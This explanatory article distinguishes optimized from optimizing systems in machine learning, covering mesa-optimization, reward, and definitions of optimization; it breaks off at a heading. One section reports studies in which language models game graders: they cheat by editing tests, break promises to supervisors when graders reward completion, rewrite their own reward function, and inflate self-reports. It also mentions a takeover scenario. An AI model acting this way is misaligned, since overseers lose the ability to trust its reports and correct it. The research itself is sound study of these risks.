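# Optimized systems versus optimizing systems in machine learning

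## What is the difference between being optimized and optimizing?

In machine learning, an *optimized system* is one whose design or internal settings were found by a search, while an *optimizing system* itself searches when it runs. Search here means generating or comparing alternatives and keeping those that score better on some objective. A simple spam filter is a typical optimized system. Engineers run a procedure that adjusts its settings until it sorts a large set of old emails correctly, and the filter then applies the same fixed calculation to each new email. A classical chess program is an optimizing system because it compares thousands of continuations before each move, even if a programmer wrote all of it by hand. A system can have either property, both, or neither.

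In ordinary speech, saying that a model "optimizes for" low error can mean either that training shaped the model until it made few errors, or that the model searches for low-error answers each time someone uses it. This ambiguity causes the most trouble with neural networks, because training a network is always a search, but nobody specifies what the trained network should do internally.

### Training and run time

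A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of a network that tells cats from dogs in pictures. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn these into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. It does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero) and passes the outcome to the next layer. One run from the input through all the layers to the output is a *forward pass*.

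A network with arbitrary weights produces useless output. *Training* finds better weights by lowering the *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. A common choice is the sum of the squared errors. The usual way to lower the loss is *gradient descent*, which Hanada compares to finding the lowest point of a dark landscape by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and stopping it. The ball's position represents the weights, and the height of the ground represents the loss. Each step changes every weight θ to θ − ε · ∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is its slope with respect to that weight, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. If the steps are small enough, the loss falls each time, but the ball may not settle in the deepest valley.

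In the smallest possible case, a network has a single weight w, multiplies its input by w, and trains on one example with input 2 and right answer 6. The loss is ½(6 − 2w)². At w = 0 the loss is 18 and its slope is −12, so with ε = 0.1 the first step moves w to 1.2 and cuts the loss to 6.48. The second step moves w to 1.92 and cuts the loss to about 2.33. Further steps bring w arbitrarily close to 3. After training stops, the model is given the input 5 and outputs 15. It does this with one multiplication, without comparing alternatives or using the loss that guided every step of training. This later period, when people use a model instead of training it, is called *run time*, or inference.

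Often no list of right answers exists. *Reinforcement learning* instead uses a *reward*, a number for how well an action or a response turned out. The network serves as a *policy*, which maps what an agent observes to what it does, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In the policy gradient, the simplest method Hanada describes, the current network produces some responses, each response gets a reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-reward responses become more probable. The formula is almost the same as for learning from right answers, except that it weights each response by its reward.

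### Judging by effects: the bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, published two counterexamples to definitions of optimization based on a system's effects. Under such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did some random thing instead.

The first, which he credited to his fellow researcher Abram Demski, is a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. If the lid were loose or had a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. A tight lid keeps far more water in the bottle, so by the definition it optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan answered that the lid is just a rigid object and that its designer did the optimizing. A defender of the definition could adopt a version proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which counts a thing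 as an optimizer only if that is the simpler description of it. The lid would then not count, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description.

Filan's second counterexample, his own liver, rules out that reply, because a liver is complicated and hard to describe mechanically. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. If the rest of his body stays the same, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to make the balance much higher. Judging the liver by these effects would wrongly class it as an excellent maximizer of his bank balance, when its functions are to break down toxins, make proteins and produce chemicals for digestion. It contributes to his income because evolution selected for bodies that survive and reproduce, and a living body can hold a job.

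Filan had no replacement definition, but he thought one should refer to the algorithm a system runs. He recognized gradient ascent (gradient descent, but maximizing the objective) as optimization because he could see that each step improves the objective a little. He argued that, ideally, a person could apply the definition to a program's source code without running it, since one reason to want a definition is to avoid accidentally running a dangerous optimizer.

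### A definition by internal structure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms meet this definition, and so does gradient descent, which searches the space of possible weights with the loss as its objective. The paper's leading example of something that is not an optimizer is the bottle cap, which runs no algorithm at all. Image classifiers do run an algorithm, but Hubinger and colleagues hold that it is generally not a search, even when training has pushed them hard towards low error.

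Researchers still dispute whether this is the right definition, but it separates two things that an effects-based definition fails to distinguish. Hubinger and colleagues use *purpose* for what a designer or training process optimized a system to do, and *goal* for what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but it may not have a goal. Two systems with the same purpose and the same behaviour can differ in whether they have a goal.

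*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019), an informal companion to the paper by one of its co-authors, adds a second way in which purpose and goal can differ. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, whereas humans have goals that differ from the one evolution selected them for. People want families or a legacy, but few try to maximize the number of their descendants. So even when a trained model pursues a goal, its training objective does not determine what that goal is.

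The paper also introduced terms for the case where one optimizer produces another. The *base optimizer* is the training process, usually gradient descent, and its criterion is the *base objective*. If the trained model runs an optimization algorithm of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion by which it ranks its options is the *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer, such as a system that tunes gradient descent, is one level above the base optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

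Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever internal criterion happened to give good results during training. Hubinger and colleagues treat the subject as a safety problem because the two objectives may match on the training examples and differ elsewhere.

A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective that an ideal observer would infer from its behavior. Anything has one, even a bottle cap, because it perfectly meets the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The behavioral objective of a system that does not search may be just as uninformative.

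### Two programs that play the same game

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show that behaviour can leave the matter open. Suppose that it is X's turn in this position:

```
O | O | .
X | X | O
. | X | .
```

The first program searches the game tree by trying each of the three empty squares and following every line of play to the end. It scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If X takes either bottom corner, O completes the top row, so both moves score −1. If X takes the top right, O has two replies. Taking the bottom right lets X complete a diagonal (+1), while taking the bottom left blocks the diagonal and leads to a draw (0). The program assumes O will choose the reply that is worse for X, so the top right scores 0. This is the highest of the three scores, so the program plays there.

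The second program holds a table with one move for each position. It looks up this position, finds "top right" and plays there.

A programmer can make the two programs always choose the same moves by running the first once on every position and storing its answers in the second's table. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so the table is short. But the programs do very different amounts of work to choose a move. According to the University of Alberta's course notes *tic-tac-toe game*, the full tree from the empty board has fewer than 986,410 nodes, and a search that stops looking at alternatives once it finds a winning move can solve the game with 129,988. The second program needs one lookup. Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the first program is an optimizer and the second is not, even though a search produced every entry in its table.

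The entries of such a table can also come from trial and error. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a device, first built from matchboxes and coloured beads, that learned the game this way. It had 304 boxes, one for each layout it might face (counting rotations and mirror images as the same), and each colour of bead stood for a move. To get a move, the operator shook the right box and saw which bead rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each played bead to its box with three more of the same colour. After a loss, the operator left the played beads out. In a 1961 tournament, Michie played the best strategy he could, and after about twenty games the device was consistently drawing with him.

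In modern terms, the beads are the weights, the extra beads are the reward, and the full set of boxes is the policy. Shaking a box picks a move at random, without comparing it with other moves. This is a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately, and Hubinger and colleagues say such a model will never be a mesa-optimizer. They add that training doesn't need to produce a mesa-optimizer for tic-tac-toe, since simple rules are enough for perfect play.

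### Three questions to ask of any system

Most of the confusion between being optimized and optimizing goes away if one asks what is being varied in a supposed case of optimization, what scores the variants, and when this happens.

| Case | What is varied | What scores the variants | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-weight model, in training | The weight w | The loss | Before use |
| One-weight model, in use | Nothing | Nothing | – |
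| Bottle cap | Possible designs | The designer's judgement of how well each holds water | Before manufacture |
| Matchbox device, learning | The number of beads of each colour | The result of the game | After each game |
| Matchbox device, choosing a move | Nothing; the bead is a random draw | Nothing | – |
| Game-tree program | Lines of play | Win, draw or loss for X | At every move |

The "when" column matters because the same device can vary its settings at one time and apply them unchanged at another. "Before use" and "in use" are not always as separate as they are for a model whose weights stay fixed after training. The matchboxes, for example, kept changing from game to game while people were playing against them.

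A mesa-optimizer would be both optimized and optimizing. In training, gradient descent varies the network's weights, which are scored by the base objective. At run time, the network varies plans or moves, which are scored by the mesa-objective. Engineers can easily describe the first process for any network because they wrote the training code, but for the second they have only the weights. Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that it would be hard to say whether a given model is an optimizer, because networks are difficult to interpret and the term "optimizer" lacked a precise general definition. Researchers have since found some trained networks that do perform search.

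## Why does training by optimization not make a model an optimizer?

Reinforcement learning selects models for high reward. People often infer that a model trained this way tries to get high reward, but that follows only if the model pursues something when it runs and that thing is the reward.

Training doesn't guarantee either mechanism, because it scores only a network's outputs. Two networks that give the same answers on every training example have the same loss, however they arrive at them. A training process that saw only the moves of the two tic-tac-toe programs would have given the game-tree search and the lookup table the same score. Training can also produce a mechanism that nobody wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which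 hospital took the picture.

A successfully trained model scores well on inputs like its training data, so it cannot be using a mechanism that would fail on them. Good scores do not show which of the successful mechanisms the model uses, although gradient descent reaches some of them more easily than others.

### One update, worked through

The policy gradient method shows which parts of the process use reward. A simple example is a policy with two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number for each, called a *logit*. The probability of an action is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of both exponentials. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0.

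Suppose the policy picks A and earns the reward of 1. The training rule changes each logit by the step size times the reward times the slope of the logarithm of A's probability with respect to that logit. For A's logit, the slope is 1 minus the probability of A, which is 0.5. For B's logit, it is minus the probability of B, or −0.5. With a step size of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73.

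The reward appears in this calculation once, as a multiplier. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability of A to 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50. The reward for B does not appear, so the update would have been the same if B's reward had also been 1.

Now freeze the weights and swap the payoffs, so that B pays 1 and A pays nothing. The policy still picks A 73% of the time, because it consists of two numbers and a formula that turns them into probabilities. Reward scaled the update but was never an input to the policy. Only further training can correct the mistake:

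| Stage | Logits of A and B | Probability of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one rewarded choice of A | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Weights frozen, payoffs swapped | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Training resumed, one rewarded choice of B | −0.23 and 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

When the reward changes, the policy adapts only through further training. The example shows that reward can shape a policy without being represented in it, so a model trained by optimization is not necessarily an optimizer. However, a policy made of two numbers is too simple to pursue any goal, and a large network could learn to represent its own payoffs.

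### Selected for an outcome, or aiming at it

The same confusion arises outside machine learning. *Optimisation*, an online essay, contrasts *selective* with *predictive* processes. Something can be very good at bringing about an outcome because predictions about how to get there guide its behaviour, or because some process selected the behaviour for leading there. Bacteria developing antibiotic resistance are a selective case, and a hacker trying to break into a secure system is a predictive one. In machine learning, the essay classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective and tree search in Connect Four as predictive. It lists AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trains its policy on games it has played out itself, as a mixture of the two.

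According to the essay, people who mistake a selected system for one that predicts expect it to handle unfamiliar conditions better than it does, and they attribute intentions to it. They may also underestimate how much optimization went into it, because they see little computation when it runs, as with the tic-tac-toe table.

The contrast is not exactly the same as the one between optimized and optimizing systems. *Optimisation* counts behaviour as guided by predictions even if only the thing's designer made them. A bottle cap's behaviour would then count, because an engineer foresaw what the cap would do, even though it is not an optimizing system.

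One reader of the essay objected that gradient descent is not a selective process. Evolution culls some variants in a population and lets the rest multiply, whereas gradient descent has a single set of weights and no other candidates to reject. The reader thought this difference might matter in practice, and cited work in which evolutionary methods and gradient descent had different effects on a language model. Another reader replied that gradient descent in effect selects among all the small steps it could take from its current position, ranking them by the local slope of the loss. On this view, evolution also works locally and with almost no foresight.

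The objection is right that gradient descent, in the one-weight model, followed the slope at each step without trying any rival value. But the case against inferring that an optimized model is itself an optimizer requires that the score depend on outputs and that scoring stop when training stops, not that there be a population. Gradient descent meets both requirements.

### Turner's argument about reward

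In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimize for reward. He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. This definition concerns an agent's preferences, so running a search is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

Turner's main argument is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the presses strengthen the computations the robot used to recognize trash, grab it, and find the can. The robot therefore develops trash-related habits. If it later learns that the button causes these changes, it still has no particular reason to press the button, because no thought about the button ever led to a press. Turner proposed replacing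 the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the suggestion that the agent must enjoy or want it.

He also answered the argument from selection. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it cannot favour an agent that cares about reward over one that cares about the goal or about red objects. Human goals also differ from what evolution selected for, which he gave as a counterexample to the general rule that agents come to care about what they are selected for.

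One possible objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that these theorems assume more thorough exploration than any real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also argued that an intelligent agent that already cares about collecting trash would foresee that pressing its own reward button would turn it into a button-presser, and so would not press it. This may be right, but it assumes that the agent predicts the effects of its own training, which the argument from mechanism does not.

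### Where reward can become the target

Turner limited his claim to *model-free* policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy from experience without a model of what its actions will lead to. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern thought this left out too much and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

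The clearest cases of optimizing systems are agents that plan with a model of the reward. For example, a two-action agent might store a predicted reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and choose the action with the higher prediction. If someone swaps the predictions, the agent immediately switches to B without further training, because it ranks its options by predicted reward. Its predictions can still be wrong. If the real rewards change but the original predictions don't, it keeps choosing A.

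Turner accepted the point for AIXI, a theoretical agent that is a reward maximizer by definition. He did not expect it to hold for tree search that relies on a neural network's evaluations, as in AlphaZero, and he suggested that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search at run time. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. One participant recommended distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, because "the agent's target" can mean either.

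Language models raise a different difficulty. In 2022 Turner asked why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. He later conceded that this reasoning fails for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about the grader that the model is already able to have.

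Turner still maintains that no one has shown ordinary training to produce a reward optimizer. A model that passes tests by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to do the task, but this need not mean that it values the reward signal. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude rewrote it in 8 of 33,000 trials, by Turner's count. But he acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning about "getting reward" may just be a loose way of talking about doing well.

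### Do trained language models pursue the grading signal?

Some models reason about how they will be scored. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as capabilities-focused reinforcement learning continued. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Such reasoning is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can write about a grader without acting on the thought, or act on the thought without writing it down.

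Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and a model that simply does what the developer wants produce identical outputs. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader, so that its rewards seemed to conflict with what the developer wanted, and measured whether the models' behaviour changed with those beliefs.

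Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership wants another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then measured the difference in how often the two copies used a given style. Earlier trials that named only the grader's preference had not worked, because models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may recognize a test and behave accordingly.

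They first tried the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, showed little change, so the increase is unlikely to be explained by the models becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

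The largest effect came in a task where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then cannot finish the job without breaking the promise. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

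A simple drive to finish coding tasks would not explain the late checkpoint's behaviour, since the checkpoint usually kept its promise when its documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

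These results weaken any general claim that training leaves reward out of the model. The late o3 checkpoint responded strongly when its beliefs about payoffs changed, while the frozen two-action policy could not respond to a change in the payoffs themselves. But the evidence that this response grew during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the growth was smaller and uneven on two of the four main sets of tasks. The method cannot distinguish a model that pursues approval as an end from one that pursues it as a means to something else. It also does not show that the model searches, since a model could act directly on a belief about what the grader favors without comparing alternatives.

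Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a study of a somewhat different version of the model during its training on coding tasks. Researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions, which can be wrong, and checked it against a separate measurement. Signs that the model represented a grader were common in some training environments and increased over training, though the model's text usually didn't mention one. Most signs indicated only that the model represented a grader as existing, but some suggested that it was shaping its work to satisfy one.

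To test whether this representation affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it while the model worked. This made the model less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own virtues or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, but the content of its solutions changed little. Signs of grader awareness were rare in coding sessions from Anthropic's everyday use. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits also became rarer, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must depend partly on something else.

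## How should an optimizing system be defined?

If an optimizer is defined as a system that searches internally, then a thermostat, a growing tree and perhaps a guided missile don't qualify, although all of them reach particular outcomes despite disturbances. Rival definitions include some of these systems. The AI safety research group Dovetail writes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition, although people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it.

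### Optimization power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measured optimization by how small a target a process hits. The calculation needs an ordering of outcomes from worst to best, and a way to count the possible outcomes:

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 represents 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The second best of eight outcomes represents 2 bits, because it is in the top quarter. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

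Any result scores highly under some preference ordering. Thirty coin flips give one of about a billion possible sequences, so whichever sequence comes up scores 30 bits under an ordering that ranks it above all the others. Yudkowsky therefore required that optimization be the simpler description. If a coin always comes up heads, that description is enough without attributing a goal to the coin. He acknowledged that this condition depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human being as a set of moving parts.

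The choice of possible outcomes causes more trouble. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. One reader objected that if two buttons sit side by side, and one produces the best possible world while the other produces a taco, pressing the first scores far more bits even though both are equally easy to press. A taco is also easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. A default distribution could account for that, but the reader thought finding the right one was most of the original problem.

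Filan's bottle cap and liver pass the test of making an outcome much better than it would be without them, though neither is an optimizer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he described an optimizer that fails the test. The idea comes from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person freely does something that a hidden device would otherwise have forced them to do. Filan imagines playing Go fairly well by considering possible moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, but he is clearly not trying to lose. If his side would win 99% of the time without him, a win counts as only about 0.01 bits of optimization.

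One reader replied that Filan may be optimizing for something else, such as winning by himself. But any behaviour is optimal for some goal, so this defence has to allow only simple goals. The same reader thought the defence would also have to account for what the player believes, since Filan does not know that Shin is there.

### Flint's basin of attraction

Filan thought that a definition by Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, gives the right answer in the Go case, at least against a weaker opponent. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. Builders, their materials and the site form one optimizing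 system in this sense, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

His main computer example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2). The estimate starts at 1, where the slope is −4. Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the program continues until it settles at about 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, so the next step moves the estimate to 2.916, and later steps bring it back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote a variable they were using.

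Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, but with this step size the basin does not include every number. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. Negative estimates close to zero lead to −√2. From 20, the first step overshoots to about −11.8, and the program again ends at −√2. Above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit. This is consistent with the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge, but it shows that a system that recovers from one disturbance may not recover from a larger one.

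He proposed three ways to compare such systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball in a valley still reaches the bottom if someone moves it, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.
- **Duality** is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase separates easily. A tree does not, and it can regrow even after someone cuts it through at the trunk.
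- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target without making it less effective. Changing a few memory cells could send the robot's vase somewhere else, but no comparable change would make the ball roll to a different place.

A capped bottle of water fails Flint's test because the water is already in the target configuration, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit if something nudges it. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes when a person earns money. The person and the economy together are an optimizing system in his sense, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

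The ball in the valley is a difficult case because it passes the test without computing anything. Dovetail accepts this result and considers agents the more interesting optimizers. A program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving one equation fails the test, even though it solves an optimization problem, because it has no running estimate that could recover from a disturbance.

Convergence can also be a matter of degree. In the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, one participant called language models without further training less optimizer-like than the Go program AlphaGo. A different prompt can radically change what such a model does, while AlphaGo always plays to win.

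### Selection and control

Abram Demski, whose bottle cap example Filan had used, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the word "optimizer" covers two clusters of processes. A *selection* process can try any option, get a score for it and try another, and only its final output matters. Training a network by gradient descent is a typical case. A *control* process follows a single path, and each action affects which options remain. A heat-seeking missile, for example, cannot fly several courses and keep the best one, so measuring its optimization power in bits requires a judgement about what else could have happened.

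A thermostat is a simple controller with a sensor, a way to act, and a rule for correcting the temperature. A guided missile may also have a simple model of where its target is, but Demski supposed that it calculates its course by formula. If so, it has no goal under the internal-search definition, even though it represents an objective and works out how to reach it. A chess program is a controller because every move counts in the real game, but it uses selection to choose each move, comparing many possible continuations. Demski thought that systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this sequence.

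Conversely, a selection process can contain a control problem. An efficient search has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and this is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing time that the search cannot recover.

Demski tried to find a precise distinction between selection and control but could not. Perfect feedback does not distinguish them, because gradient descent, a form of selection, often works with noisy scores, and a thermostat with perfect readings would still be a controller. His best attempt was that only the end result matters in selection, while in control each outcome matters as it happens. Evolution is a counterexample because it is clearly a selection process but runs continuously, with organisms living and dying along the way. He suggested that the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

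### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, drew a narrower distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). The word can mean a system that solves a stated optimization problem or one that pushes its environment in a particular direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best values for some quantities under linear constraints, is an optimizer in the first sense, but there would be no reason to expect a robot connected to its output to achieve anything. A simple reinforcement learning agent that stores its values in a table is an optimizer in the second sense, even though it doesn't run an optimization algorithm internally.

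Skalse used this to criticize an argument in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom suggested that software searching for a solution might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Skalse objected that Bostrom doesn't explain how software would get from solving problems to steering the world.

One reader replied that every optimizer in the first sense is also one in the second, because a real solver is a physical machine that changes its surroundings, even if it changes only its own memory. Skalse answered by comparing a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first may even be the better solver. This is a good answer to the general claim, because a system can affect the world without steering it.

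Evan Hubinger was concerned that training could turn a problem-solver into an agent, even though a problem-solver left alone will not generally turn itself into one. He expected many models to become problem-solvers early in training and agents later.

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth distinguishes searching through physical objects from searching through a representation of them. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock from a pile without exceeding a reference weight. They can put the rocks on a balance one by one, discard any that are too heavy, and keep the heaviest so far. Or they can weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and make the same comparisons on the numbers. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first searches the *territory* and the second searches a *map*.

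Making the map takes extra work, but people can make it before they know what questions they will use it to answer, and can reuse it for other questions later. It also adds sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a measurement matched to the wrong rock. Wentworth classifies thermostats and heat-seeking missiles as searches in the territory, and route planners as searches in a map.

Several readers doubted that the boundary is sharp, since a spreadsheet is also a physical object and a person looking for an ice cream stand uses both a phone map and their eyes. One suggested that even a thermostat has a map, though a very abstract one with two states. Wentworth left open how to recognize a map, or a search running on it, inside a physical system. This is difficult in a trained network because its weights are not labeled.

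### Definitions by best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, then

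P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested it on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, it was more than 200 million times as likely to be a device as an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, it was about 940 times as likely to be an agent. An agent was also nearly 100,000 times as likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would have had difficulty getting there at all.

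AlphaGo's policy network, an example given by Orseau and colleagues, is the hardest case for anyone who wants to know whether a system searches. The network proposes moves, and it plays Go at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. The researchers therefore say that the network may strongly invite the intentional stance although it is entirely reactive.

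The result also depends on what the observer knows. Someone with the network's weights can calculate each move exactly without mentioning a goal. Filan rejected such definitions for that reason. Looking back on his bottle cap argument, he later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the source-code test he had asked for.

Other researchers have changed the test. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) bases it on whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them, instead of whether that description predicts best. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, developed a related framework in which a single state combines features of belief and desire. MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), score a system by how well its decisions can be predicted from the hypothesis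 that it is optimizing a given goal. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, question whether an objective definition is possible. They imagine a mouse in a grid where every path ends in a black hole. Random movement there looks the same as seeking the black hole, and whether the mouse can "affect" the outcome depends on how one models its choices. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

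Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a judgement about agency depends on prior choices, including where the system's boundary lies and what counts as a meaningful goal. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, the answer need not be arbitrary once people agree on those choices. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but people who share a frame can measure it and agree on the result.

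*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) defines an optimizer as a mathematical map that takes an amount of optimizing power k, a function g that gives each state of the world a value, and a starting probability distribution p, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution stays the same. As power increases, the expected value of g never falls. In the limit, it approaches the highest value available, and the probability concentrates on states whose value is close to that maximum. In the paper's main example, the new probability of a state x is proportional to p(x) · e^(k·g(x)).

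They illustrate the danger of a slightly wrong g with an agent that controls two railway switches. The agent agrees with the humans on the values of three of the four settings, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but it values the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 1 instead of 0. If all four settings start out equally likely, the formula puts the probability of a crash at 25% for k = 0, 31% for k = 1, 70% for k = 10 and over 99% for k = 50.

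This definition is precise, but it concerns only results. Cross and colleagues include an optimizer that puts all the probability on the best state as soon as k is above zero, however it found that state. The definition also covers a range of power levels, so it cannot be applied to a single physical machine until someone specifies what more or less power would mean for that machine. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still presents a precise definition of goals and beliefs as something for mathematicians to work towards, and treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat below a chess engine.

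### Five test cases

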